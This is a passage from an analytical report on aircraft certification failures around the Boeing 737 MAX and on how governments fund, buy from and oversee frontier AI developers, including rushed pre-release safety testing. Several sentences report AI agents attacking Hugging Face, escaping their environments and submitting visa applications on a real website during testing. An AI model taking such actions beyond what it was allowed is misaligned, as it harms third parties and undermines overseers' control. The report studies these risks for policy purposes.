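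In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, which had new engines, and promised that it would use up to 15% less fuel. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that he saw little reason to put new engines on the 737 and that Boeing would probably build a new aircraft. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. In July it announced an order for 260 of them and promised to buy 100 updated 737s. Boeing formally launched the 737 MAX on 30 August 2011. One analyst put the cost of an entirely new aircraft at about $10 billion and that of fitting new engines to the 737 at about $3 billion.

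Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines time and money. In December 2011 it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

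### MCAS and what Boeing withheld

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, was too high. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

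The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced several warnings inside Boeing:

| Date | Inside Boeing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and calls the result "catastrophic"; FAA guidance assumes four seconds | The committee finds no evidence that Boeing told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training | A Boeing employee who represents the FAA agrees to the plan |
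| 2015 | Another such representative asks whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | Boeing keeps the single-sensor design |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a stronger MCAS that also works at low speed | Hours later Boeing asks the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual; the officials who agree do not know about the change |
| June 2016 | A representative raises concerns about faulty sensors and repeated activation | Colleagues dismiss the concerns, and the FAA does not hear of them |
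| August 2017 | Boeing finds that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors does not work on most aircraft | It plans a repair for 2020 and does not tell airlines |

Boeing did not repeat its safety analysis after strengthening MCAS. The chief engineer who approved the change later said he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

### How delegated certification worked

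Regulators in many countries delegate checks to manufacturers' staff because they cannot employ enough specialists in every aircraft system. The FAA has done so for more than 50 years. In earlier decades it appointed individual engineers and dealt with them directly. Under a programme it created in 2005, it authorises a whole unit within the manufacturer, whose members remain company employees.

The FAA intended to delegate routine work and keep control of new or safety-critical designs. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. This share was not unusual, since in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

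Boeing's representatives depended on the company for their pay and promotion, much as the pollution auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants they inspected. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Several representatives recognised dangers in MCAS, but they had no duty to tell the FAA everything they knew, so it lost much of the benefit of their expertise.

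### Two crashes in less than five months

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit suggested switching off power to the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS moved, and the crew landed safely. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators blamed the design and Boeing's assumptions about pilots, as well as a badly calibrated sensor and maintenance mistakes.

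The FAA reminded pilots of the existing procedure for unwanted stabiliser movement, without naming MCAS. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 another sensor failure triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

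The decisions to keep the DC-10 flying in 1972 and the 737 MAX flying in 2018 were also release decisions. Delay costs more at that stage because grounding a fleet keeps airlines from using aircraft they have already bought. A regulator therefore faces pressure from the airlines as well as the manufacturer.

### Weighing the explanations for the MAX

Nothing in the committee's findings suggests that Boeing tested less because it expected the government to rescue it. In March 2020, after the grounding and the start of the pandemic, Boeing asked for at least $60 billion in government support for the aerospace industry. It then raised $25 billion from private investors and took no federal loan. Those investors may have assumed that the government would not let Boeing fail, but that is weak evidence of how the company designed MCAS years earlier.

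The cost of a new aircraft made updating the 737 attractive, and Boeing had already lost many billions of dollars building its 787. But the company was not short of cash. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks, about six times the estimated cost of a new aircraft. Boeing still kept the MAX programme on a strict budget, as BP did with its refinery. In 2012 managers cut 2,000 hours of work from testing the MAX's electronics to save money.

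**Competition** best explains why Boeing chose to update the 737 and why it hurried. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. Competition also explains why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, since airlines could compare the cost of training their pilots on each manufacturer's aircraft. But competition from the A320neo did not force Boeing to rely on one sensor or withhold a test result.

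Boeing also misjudged the danger. The grounding had cost it nearly $19 billion by January 2020, so saving $200 million to $400 million under the Southwest contract was worthwhile only if doing so raised the probability of such a loss by less than about one to two percentage points. The true saving was larger because other airlines also wanted to avoid the training, but the comparison shows how a company can harm its own owners by underestimating a risk.

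The committee described the FAA's weak oversight as regulatory capture, but some of its evidence suggests that Boeing deceived the agency instead. A company that controls its regulator has little need to hide a system's existence or power from it. The better evidence for capture is that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's defences against lightning. In a draft survey, 56% of the FAA's certification staff said that outside influence on the agency was too strong and affected safety.

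Reliance on the industry's expertise could have produced many of the same failures even without capture. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that delegation was still a sound way to certify aircraft, but recommended improvements. Competition explains Boeing's goals better than any other pressure, and delegation made it easier for Boeing to pursue them without the FAA noticing. The records cannot show how much competition and delegation each contributed to the crashes, because no similar aircraft was certified by an independent examiner under the same competitive pressure.

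### Whether Boeing's importance softened the penalties

In January 2021 Boeing admitted misleading the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution. This included $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for victims' families and a criminal fine of $243.6 million. The fine was roughly what prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, so it removed the gain but added no further deterrent.

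Three years later prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms in December 2024. In May 2025 the Justice Department offered to drop the case in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety, a total that included money already paid. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge, although he doubted that the agreement served the public interest. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

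Boeing makes military aircraft and is one of America's largest exporters. A conviction could have complicated its defence contracts, which gave the government a reason to settle. But Toyota, which has no comparable role in American defence, also avoided a conviction in 2014 after misleading the public about safety defects, and General Motors avoided one in 2015. Both carmakers paid penalties far larger than Boeing's original fine, with Toyota paying $1.2 billion. The charges and legal calculations differed, so the gap does not prove that the government favoured Boeing.

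The fines were small beside the cost of the grounding, which lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing had earned an estimated $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a $19 billion loss equalled the profit on roughly 1,300 to 1,600 aircraft. Any political protection was therefore far from complete. Managers were better protected than shareholders. Boeing dismissed its chief executive in December 2019, but he left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits.

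### The door plug and certification since 2024

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and left out its four bolts when they put it back. It blamed poor training and supervision at Boeing and said that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed. A better certification process for new designs would not have prevented this accident, because it resulted from a production failure rather than a design failure like MCAS.

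The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month until October 2025. In September 2025 it sought $3.1 million in fines, partly over the door plug, according to The Independent's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. That is about a quarter of the estimated profit on one MAX before the crashes, though the law limits how much the FAA can fine.

In the same month the FAA partly restored Boeing's power to inspect each finished aircraft and certify it as safe to fly, which it had withdrawn for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and FAA inspectors began certifying aircraft in alternate weeks, which the FAA said would free more of its staff to check work on the production line. This power is separate from the approval of a new design.

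Congress changed how the FAA approves aircraft designs with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids managers from interfering with their work.

The Act also required aircraft certified after December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting crews to faults. The smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were not going to be certified in time. Boeing warned that it might cancel the MAX 10 and openly lobbied Congress to change the law by adding an exemption, which is different from persuading an official to overlook a fault. Congress granted the exemption but required other safety improvements, including an additional check on the angle-of-attack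 sensors.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 in 2026, a few months before the MAX 10, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*. The agency approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, more than five years after its first test flight. Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) reports that Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights and that the MAX 10 was the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act. Airlines had ordered 1,555 MAX 10s, more than 30% of all outstanding MAX orders, so the delay affected a large part of Boeing's business.

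Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy presented the certificate at Boeing's factory that day and called it a major win for American manufacturing, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The FAA is part of his department. The long review shows that the agency could make Boeing wait, even under an administration eager to see the company's aircraft sold.

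## Governments as backers, customers and checkers of AI developers

The same government may invest in an AI developer, buy its models and judge whether they are safe to release. The US government has so far supported frontier AI developers mainly through contracts, tax breaks and faster permits. OpenAI has raised the possibility of federal loan guarantees and a public shareholding, while the White House has ruled out a bailout.

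### The "backstop" remark and its retraction

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could make AI chips cheaper to finance and let companies borrow more without putting in more of their own money. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government guarantee and that the word had muddied her point. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models, so if one failed, others would take its place.

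Friar had described a loan guarantee, which differs from a promise to save a failing company because it lowers interest payments from the first day. In the earlier example, a company that borrows $60 billion at 8% tests for 2.4 months. If a guarantee cut the rate to 6%, the cost of delay would fall from $0.6 billion to $0.5 billion a month and testing would lengthen to 2.8 months. But if the owners also expected the state to cover half of their own loss, they would test for only 1.4 months. A guarantee that protects only lenders is therefore less dangerous, although it would weaken market discipline.

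In a letter to the White House in late October 2025, OpenAI had already proposed extending a 35% tax credit for qualifying investment in chip factories to AI servers, data centres and parts for the electricity grid. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* also quotes its request for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand industrial capacity, and contrasts it with Altman's denial. The contrast is weaker than it looks because OpenAI wanted the grants and loans for manufacturers in its supply chain, not for itself, and Altman acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for chip factories. The tax credit would have helped data-centre owners more directly, but none of these requests was for a rescue.

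### Whether the government would rescue a developer

OpenAI can benefit from looking too big to fail even if the government never rescues it. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the policy commentator Leicht argues that the impression reassures investors and makes politicians reluctant to withdraw their support for the industry. He considers a bailout unlikely. The government rescued carmakers in 2009 largely to save jobs, and it backed Lockheed in 1971 because the armed forces needed the company. But OpenAI employs comparatively few people, and a collapse in demand would cast doubt on claims that the country cannot do without its technology. Other companies could also take over its chips and data centres more easily than anyone could convert a car factory. AI companies are also unpopular, so saving one would be politically damaging.

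However, Leicht sees a problem with Sacks's argument. OpenAI has large contracts with chip makers, data-centre owners and foreign governments, and its failure could lead investors to abandon the whole industry. Officials might then be unable to protect AI development in general if they let OpenAI fail. They could also take steps short of saving the company, such as supporting the lenders behind AI data centres while letting a developer's owners take the loss, much as the American authorities protected depositors but not shareholders at Silicon Valley Bank. Leicht's reasons for doubting a rescue apply less well to those lenders, some of which may be banks or insurers that the government has long protected.

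Some members of Congress want to rule out both kinds of help. *"We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself"*, an article in the left-wing outlet Common Dreams, relays a report in *The American Prospect* that Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters drafted a resolution in October 2026. It calls on Congress to refuse extra funds or exceptional regulatory support to companies and financial institutions facing collapse because of stress in the AI market, and to help harmed Americans instead. They had not introduced the resolution when the report appeared, and it would not be binding even if the House adopted it.

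Even a binding law would have the same credibility problem as a bank supervisor's threat, because a later Congress could repeal it in a crisis. The resolution could still make a bailout politically harder, because members who voted for it would have to explain why they had changed their minds.

### What lenders appear to believe

Hett and Schmidt measure expected rescue by comparing share prices with the cost of insuring debt, which works only for companies whose shares and debt both trade. OpenAI has been privately owned, and Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing only in October 2026, according to a photo caption in Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have publicly traded securities, but the prices mostly reflect businesses other than AI.

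The rising cost of insuring Oracle's debt in late 2025 indirectly suggests that investors who worried about whether OpenAI could pay Oracle did not consider a state rescue certain. They may still have expected some help. If default risk alone would justify an extra four percentage points of interest, a lender who saw a 50% chance of full rescue would ask for about two, and that rate would still rise as the borrower became riskier. To detect such an expectation, researchers would need to compare Oracle with equally risky companies outside AI, or compare prices just before and after an event such as Friar's remark.

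Credit rating agencies sometimes publish one rating for a bank on its own and a higher one that includes likely government support. A similar gap between an AI developer's ratings would be direct evidence that the agency expected a government rescue, although lenders might not share that expectation.

### Talks on a public stake in OpenAI

By 2026 OpenAI and the Trump administration had been discussing a government stake in the company for more than a year but had not agreed on terms, according to The Decoder. OpenAI could give shares to a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pay American citizens. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a more drastic version, with a one-time 50% tax on the shares of the largest AI companies and government seats on their boards. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested broadly similar funds.

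A gift of shares would not bring OpenAI any cash, so it would neither reduce the cost of delay nor pay for more testing. It would instead change the government's incentives. If the state held 10% of a company worth $850 billion, about OpenAI's value at the time, a regulator's delay that reduced that value by 2% would cost the state $1.7 billion on paper. The government would also have a reason to rescue a company whose failure would end payments to voters.

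Evidence from other industries is mixed on how strong these incentives are. Gropp and his co-authors found that state protection of a bank made that bank riskier only when it was publicly owned. At General Motors, by contrast, investigators did not blame the delayed recall on the Treasury's shares. A fund with no votes, run by people who have no role in testing, would create a smaller conflict than Sanders's board seats. Yet a board member representing the public might press the company to test for longer, which owners interested only in profit would not do.

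The federal government already owns part of other technology companies, including Intel and IBM. In August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake in Intel for $8.9 billion, paid mostly with grants it had already promised the company. The deal shows that the administration is willing to turn subsidies into ownership, though it has little direct bearing on AI testing because Intel makes chips and does not release frontier models.

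### Contracts, permits and power

As a customer, the government can reward an AI developer with contracts or withdraw its business. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The 2025 contracts were small compared with what the four recipients raise from investors, but a defence contract can reassure other customers and make the government reluctant to let the supplier fail.

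Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a customer can influence the restrictions on a model. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon held that it should be free to use the technology in any way American law allowed. In March 2026 it formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, as Jackson, Freifeld and Ljunggren report for Reuters. This put direct pressure on the release decision by penalizing Anthropic for keeping a safeguard, whereas the usual concern about state support is that it reduces the consequences of an accident for the developer.

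The government has also tried to speed up construction. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to simplify permits for large data centres, and the Energy Department chose four federal sites for them. In November the department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. Federal tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, and many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax.

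Such support does not depend on when a developer releases a model, so it gives developers no direct reason to shorten testing. Cheap power might even lower the cost of delay. But measures that help every developer build faster also let rivals catch up sooner.

### Relief for companies that report cyber incidents

On 12 November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, discussed relief from penalties for cyber incidents. Accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report based on Bloomberg, cites an unnamed official who said the purpose was to encourage AI companies to disclose serious incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report that drew on the administration's statement, says the relief was for providers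 of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies.

Later summaries support the Reuters version. In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller quotes the task force on organisations whose protections had been reasonable until recently. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a summary by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. According to that summary, the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

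The difference matters because an incident can involve both a developer and a separate victim, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Only relief for the developer would reduce the developer's expected loss, and perhaps not by much, since the recommendation concerns regulators and not private lawsuits. If fines made up $2 billion of the owners' $20 billion loss in the earlier example, removing them would shorten testing by about six days.

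Such relief could also lead companies to disclose dangers sooner. Reuters notes that AI companies often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. A company that fears punishment for reporting has a reason to keep quiet. If governments make relief depend on a prompt and complete report, they at least get something in return, which they do not with an unconditional liability cap.

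A separate dispute concerns a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups are urging Congress to extend the law before a temporary renewal expires in December. A Senate bill would also limit technology firms' liability and the states' power to enforce the rules. EPIC, an American privacy group, opposes the bill in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, arguing that AI is making security failures more common. Neither measure is a general liability cap for AI developers.

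### State money in China, Europe and the Gulf

China invests heavily in AI developers and checks their products before release. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), and city governments have bought shares in developers such as Zhipu. Some cities also subsidise computing power. A local government that has invested in a developer may be reluctant to let it close, which is how soft budget constraints usually arise.

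The Cyberspace Administration of China, the central internet regulator, requires public AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and complete a filing before launch. By the end of 2024 it had recorded 302 generative AI services. A technical standard used for these assessments lists 31 risks, many about political content, discrimination and privacy. To meet the standard, a model must acceptably answer at least 90% of a sample of test questions and refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer.

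State funding does not necessarily weaken this check, because a city's investment arm and the national regulator have different duties. It still might, since the research on political connections and workplace deaths in China found that inspectors appeared to overlook violations at well-connected companies. The filing also has a narrower purpose than most safety frameworks. A chatbot could pass it by refusing political questions, even if an agent built on the same model attacked other computers.

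The French public investment bank Bpifrance owns shares in the developer Mistral, and the European Commission proposed in 2025 to raise €20 billion for very large AI computing centres. Gulf states have invested in American developers. MGX, a state-backed firm in Abu Dhabi, bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round for Anthropic.

Gulf investors do not regulate American releases, so they face less of a conflict between ownership and oversight than the US government would. But they may have strategic reasons to keep funding a developer that other investors would abandon. If the developer comes to rely on that money, it has a soft budget constraint even though its own government has promised no support.

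### Who can delay or block a release

Of the four governments, only China's routinely requires a filing before a public launch. The others rely on voluntary tests or on powers they can use after something has gone wrong.

| Government | Check before release | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary federal access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | No general approval requirement; agencies can act under other laws |
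| European Union | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks | Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can order changes, restrict a model or withdraw it, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers | No specific power to block a frontier model |
| China | Security assessment and filing for many public services | The regulator can prevent a lawful public launch by withholding the filing |

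On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered American agencies to set up a voluntary review of AI models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that a developer can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. A classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models qualify. A model with dangerous biological knowledge but ordinary cyber capabilities could therefore fall outside the review.

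Earlier drafts had provided for a 90-day review. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his White House role, called the change a "game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. They could run the review alongside their other preparations. If he was right, the review gives officials useful information but adds little or no testing time. His remark also suggests that developers usually release a model less than 90 days after finishing it, because a longer gap would have accommodated the original review.

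The government had decided against mandatory approval before it chose the 30-day limit. Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported in May that the draft order did not require approval. The final order forbids agencies from using it as the basis for a licensing or clearance requirement, as National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes.

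Officials may still be able to stop a model. PixelMind AI, summarising a TechCrunch report, says that well-known security experts protested against a government directive that had taken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. They argued that the directive deprived defenders of their best tools while adversaries were advancing quickly, an objection that resembles the case for faster drug approval. The account is second-hand and therefore weak evidence about the details, but it suggests that the government can do more than arrange voluntary testing.

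Developers can release models in Europe without prior approval, but they must notify the European Commission when a model reaches a computing threshold. Those that signed the Commission's 2025 code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agreed to send it a report on the model's risks. Meta refused to sign. The Commission's new powers also cover models already available, so a developer that releases too early could have to withdraw a product customers depend on.

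The Hugging Face attack was an early test of incident reporting. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. California's AI safety law, SB 53, also requires developers to report critical incidents, but state officials said this one fell below the threshold. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that the EU does not require an independent investigation of such incidents. A regulator may therefore receive a report without an independent account of what went wrong.

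In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a compulsory review by the National Security Agency, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The review would lengthen testing only if it took longer than the developer's own preparations, but it would let officials see results that a developer might prefer to keep private.

### The White House Accord and who pays the auditors

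On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's owner, SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as a sign that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding".

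According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company that signed the accord agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would keep its models from entering other computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aimed to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

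Under this arrangement each company hires, and presumably pays, its own auditor. The published terms of the accord do not include the safeguards used in the Gujarat trial, which were random assignment and central payment of auditors. They also do not require an auditor to approve a model before release, so a company might launch a model even after its auditor reports a serious fault to the board committee.

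The accord's auditors also face the problem that experts have not agreed on how to measure some of the most serious risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan for compulsory evaluations for this reason. Under the plan, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would develop the missing methods with the companies it would evaluate. Cooperation may be unavoidable when developers know their models best, but it also gives them influence over what counts as a pass.

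California considered requiring annual outside audits starting in 2030, according to an Assembly committee analysis of the SB 53 bill. That start date would have given the new auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill became law. The enacted version requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If delay costs a company $200 million a month, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than the cost of four hours of delay.

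A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, deals more directly with auditors' independence. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the act would create a public register of large developers and require them to report incidents within 72 hours. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on whether auditors remained independent of the companies. Annual reports could reveal a loss of independence, but assigning auditors or changing who pays them would do more to prevent it.

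### Evidence for and against capture

Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture is difficult to apply because it begins with a standard of public interest, and no federal law sets a safety standard for frontier models. Officials have still made several changes that favour developers. They shortened the federal review from 90 days to 30. Under the 2025 AI Action Plan (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), officials were to review earlier Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations to ensure that those investigations did not advance liability theories that unduly burdened AI.

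The test also depends on whether the industry caused such changes. The industry's political spending makes that plausible. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025 from donors who included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that favours stronger safeguards, so industry money has gone to both sides. Neither figure shows that the money altered a particular federal decision.

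Personal ties are another possible channel. In their draft resolution, House progressives claim that Sacks was invested in at least 449 companies tied to AI while he worked to remove obstacles for the industry. Sacks has denied a conflict of interest, and the White House gave him ethics waivers after he agreed to sell some holdings. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published by a software vendor, lists Scott Kupor, previously managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, as a vice chair of the AI task force.

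Moves from government to industry are also common. In late 2025 the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, and the former finance minister George Osborne joined OpenAI. As with the FDA reviewers who later worked for drug companies, the appointments alone do not prove that anyone did the industry a favour.

Other government actions are hard to reconcile with capture by the whole industry. Shorouk News reports that the FTC moved towards possible legal action over product safety within days of the accord. When Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website, the task force told developers to report incidents immediately, according to Hoefer. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to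 take responsibility will not be tolerated". The directive against Anthropic's models and the Pentagon's action against the company also went against a developer's wishes.

The Pentagon dispute fits political direction better than capture or independent safety oversight, because officials punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions. The 30-day review may have a similar explanation. Mondaq describes a compromise between officials worried about national security and others who opposed regulation. An administration that already wants rapid AI progress would need little persuasion from developers to keep the review short.

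The government may also have too few specialists. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reports that the new AI security effort did not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the government's main civilian cyber agency. If officials cannot check developers' claims, more specialists would help, but a ban on hiring people from industry could make the shortage worse.

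The Justice Department has combined enforcement with support for the AI industry. In November 2026 it announced a task force that coordinates investigations involving AI and advises on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force asks prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open such an investigation and before they bring charges or settle. Coordination can prevent agencies from working against each other, but it also creates a single place where a company or politician could try to stop a case. The FAA similarly had both to enforce rules on its industry and to support it when it dealt with the DC-10.

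### Whether developers seek rules that exclude rivals

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic, which had asked for regulation, of using fear of AI to pursue regulatory capture. The argument follows Stigler's, since a large company can afford compliance costs that would deter newcomers. A $5 million audit equals 0.025% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $50 million.

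Anthropic replied that it had supported laws with exemptions for small companies. The strictest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using computing power above a very high threshold. Most start-ups would meet neither condition, so the law would do little to keep them out of the market. A well-funded challenger close to the thresholds could still face new costs just as it began to compete with the leaders.

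Whether a rule excludes competitors depends more on its details than on whether a large company supports it. An allowance for small firms reduces the risk, while vague terms and official discretion increase it. Under the June 2026 order, developers and the government together choose the trusted partners that receive early access to a model, but according to Mondaq, the order contains no criteria for choosing them. A well-connected company might gain an advantage for itself or its customers, even though the process is voluntary and sets no formal barrier to entry.

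A developer may also want regulation because, as in Gan's model, it would fall behind competitors if it slowed down alone. It could then support a rule that raises its own costs without excluding any competitor. Its motive would be easier to judge if it also supported independent auditors and mandatory publication of their results, which would make the rule harder for the developer to evade.

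## How AI developers have timed testing and release

Developers' decisions about particular models are better evidence of their priorities than the rules they say they support. The public learns about these decisions from company announcements, press reports, outside testers and system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models). These sources usually show who stopped or restricted a release, but they are much less complete about how long anyone tested the model.

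### Reports of compressed testing

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o, which it had released in May. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the safety team felt pressure to finish its tests for catastrophic risks within a week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Staff reportedly received invitations to the launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one unnamed source said. Windows Central reported that OpenAI acknowledged the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied cutting corners.

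The week of compressed tests was only part of GPT-4o's testing. Outside red-teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, had started work in early March, about two and a half months before the launch. But the compressed tests were the ones meant to detect the worst dangers, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply OpenAI's new safety framework, as the Sun Journal notes. Employees expected the model to pass. They may have been right, but if a company won't move the launch date, a bad result is unlikely to change the release decision. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which may have influenced the date.

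A second report appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate models. *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, from The Decoder, adds that GPT-4 had been tested for six months, and that sources attributed the shorter testing time to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

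Published figures only partly support the report. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, said it had spent three weeks working on o3 and o4-mini, the models OpenAI released that month. OpenAI's system card gave the length of the same work as 15 days. The report and these figures may both be right if other groups had less time. GPT-4 is also difficult to use as a comparison, because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before its release but did not say how long any of them had access.

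OpenAI's defence could be right in theory. If automation doubles the speed at which tests remove risk in the earlier model of testing, the owners' best testing time falls from 4.6 months to 3.0, and the chance of an accident at release falls from 2% to 1%. Shorter testing can therefore be safer, provided that the automated tests find the same hazards that people would have found. The people who spoke to the Financial Times said the tests had become less thorough.

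### How long outside testers had

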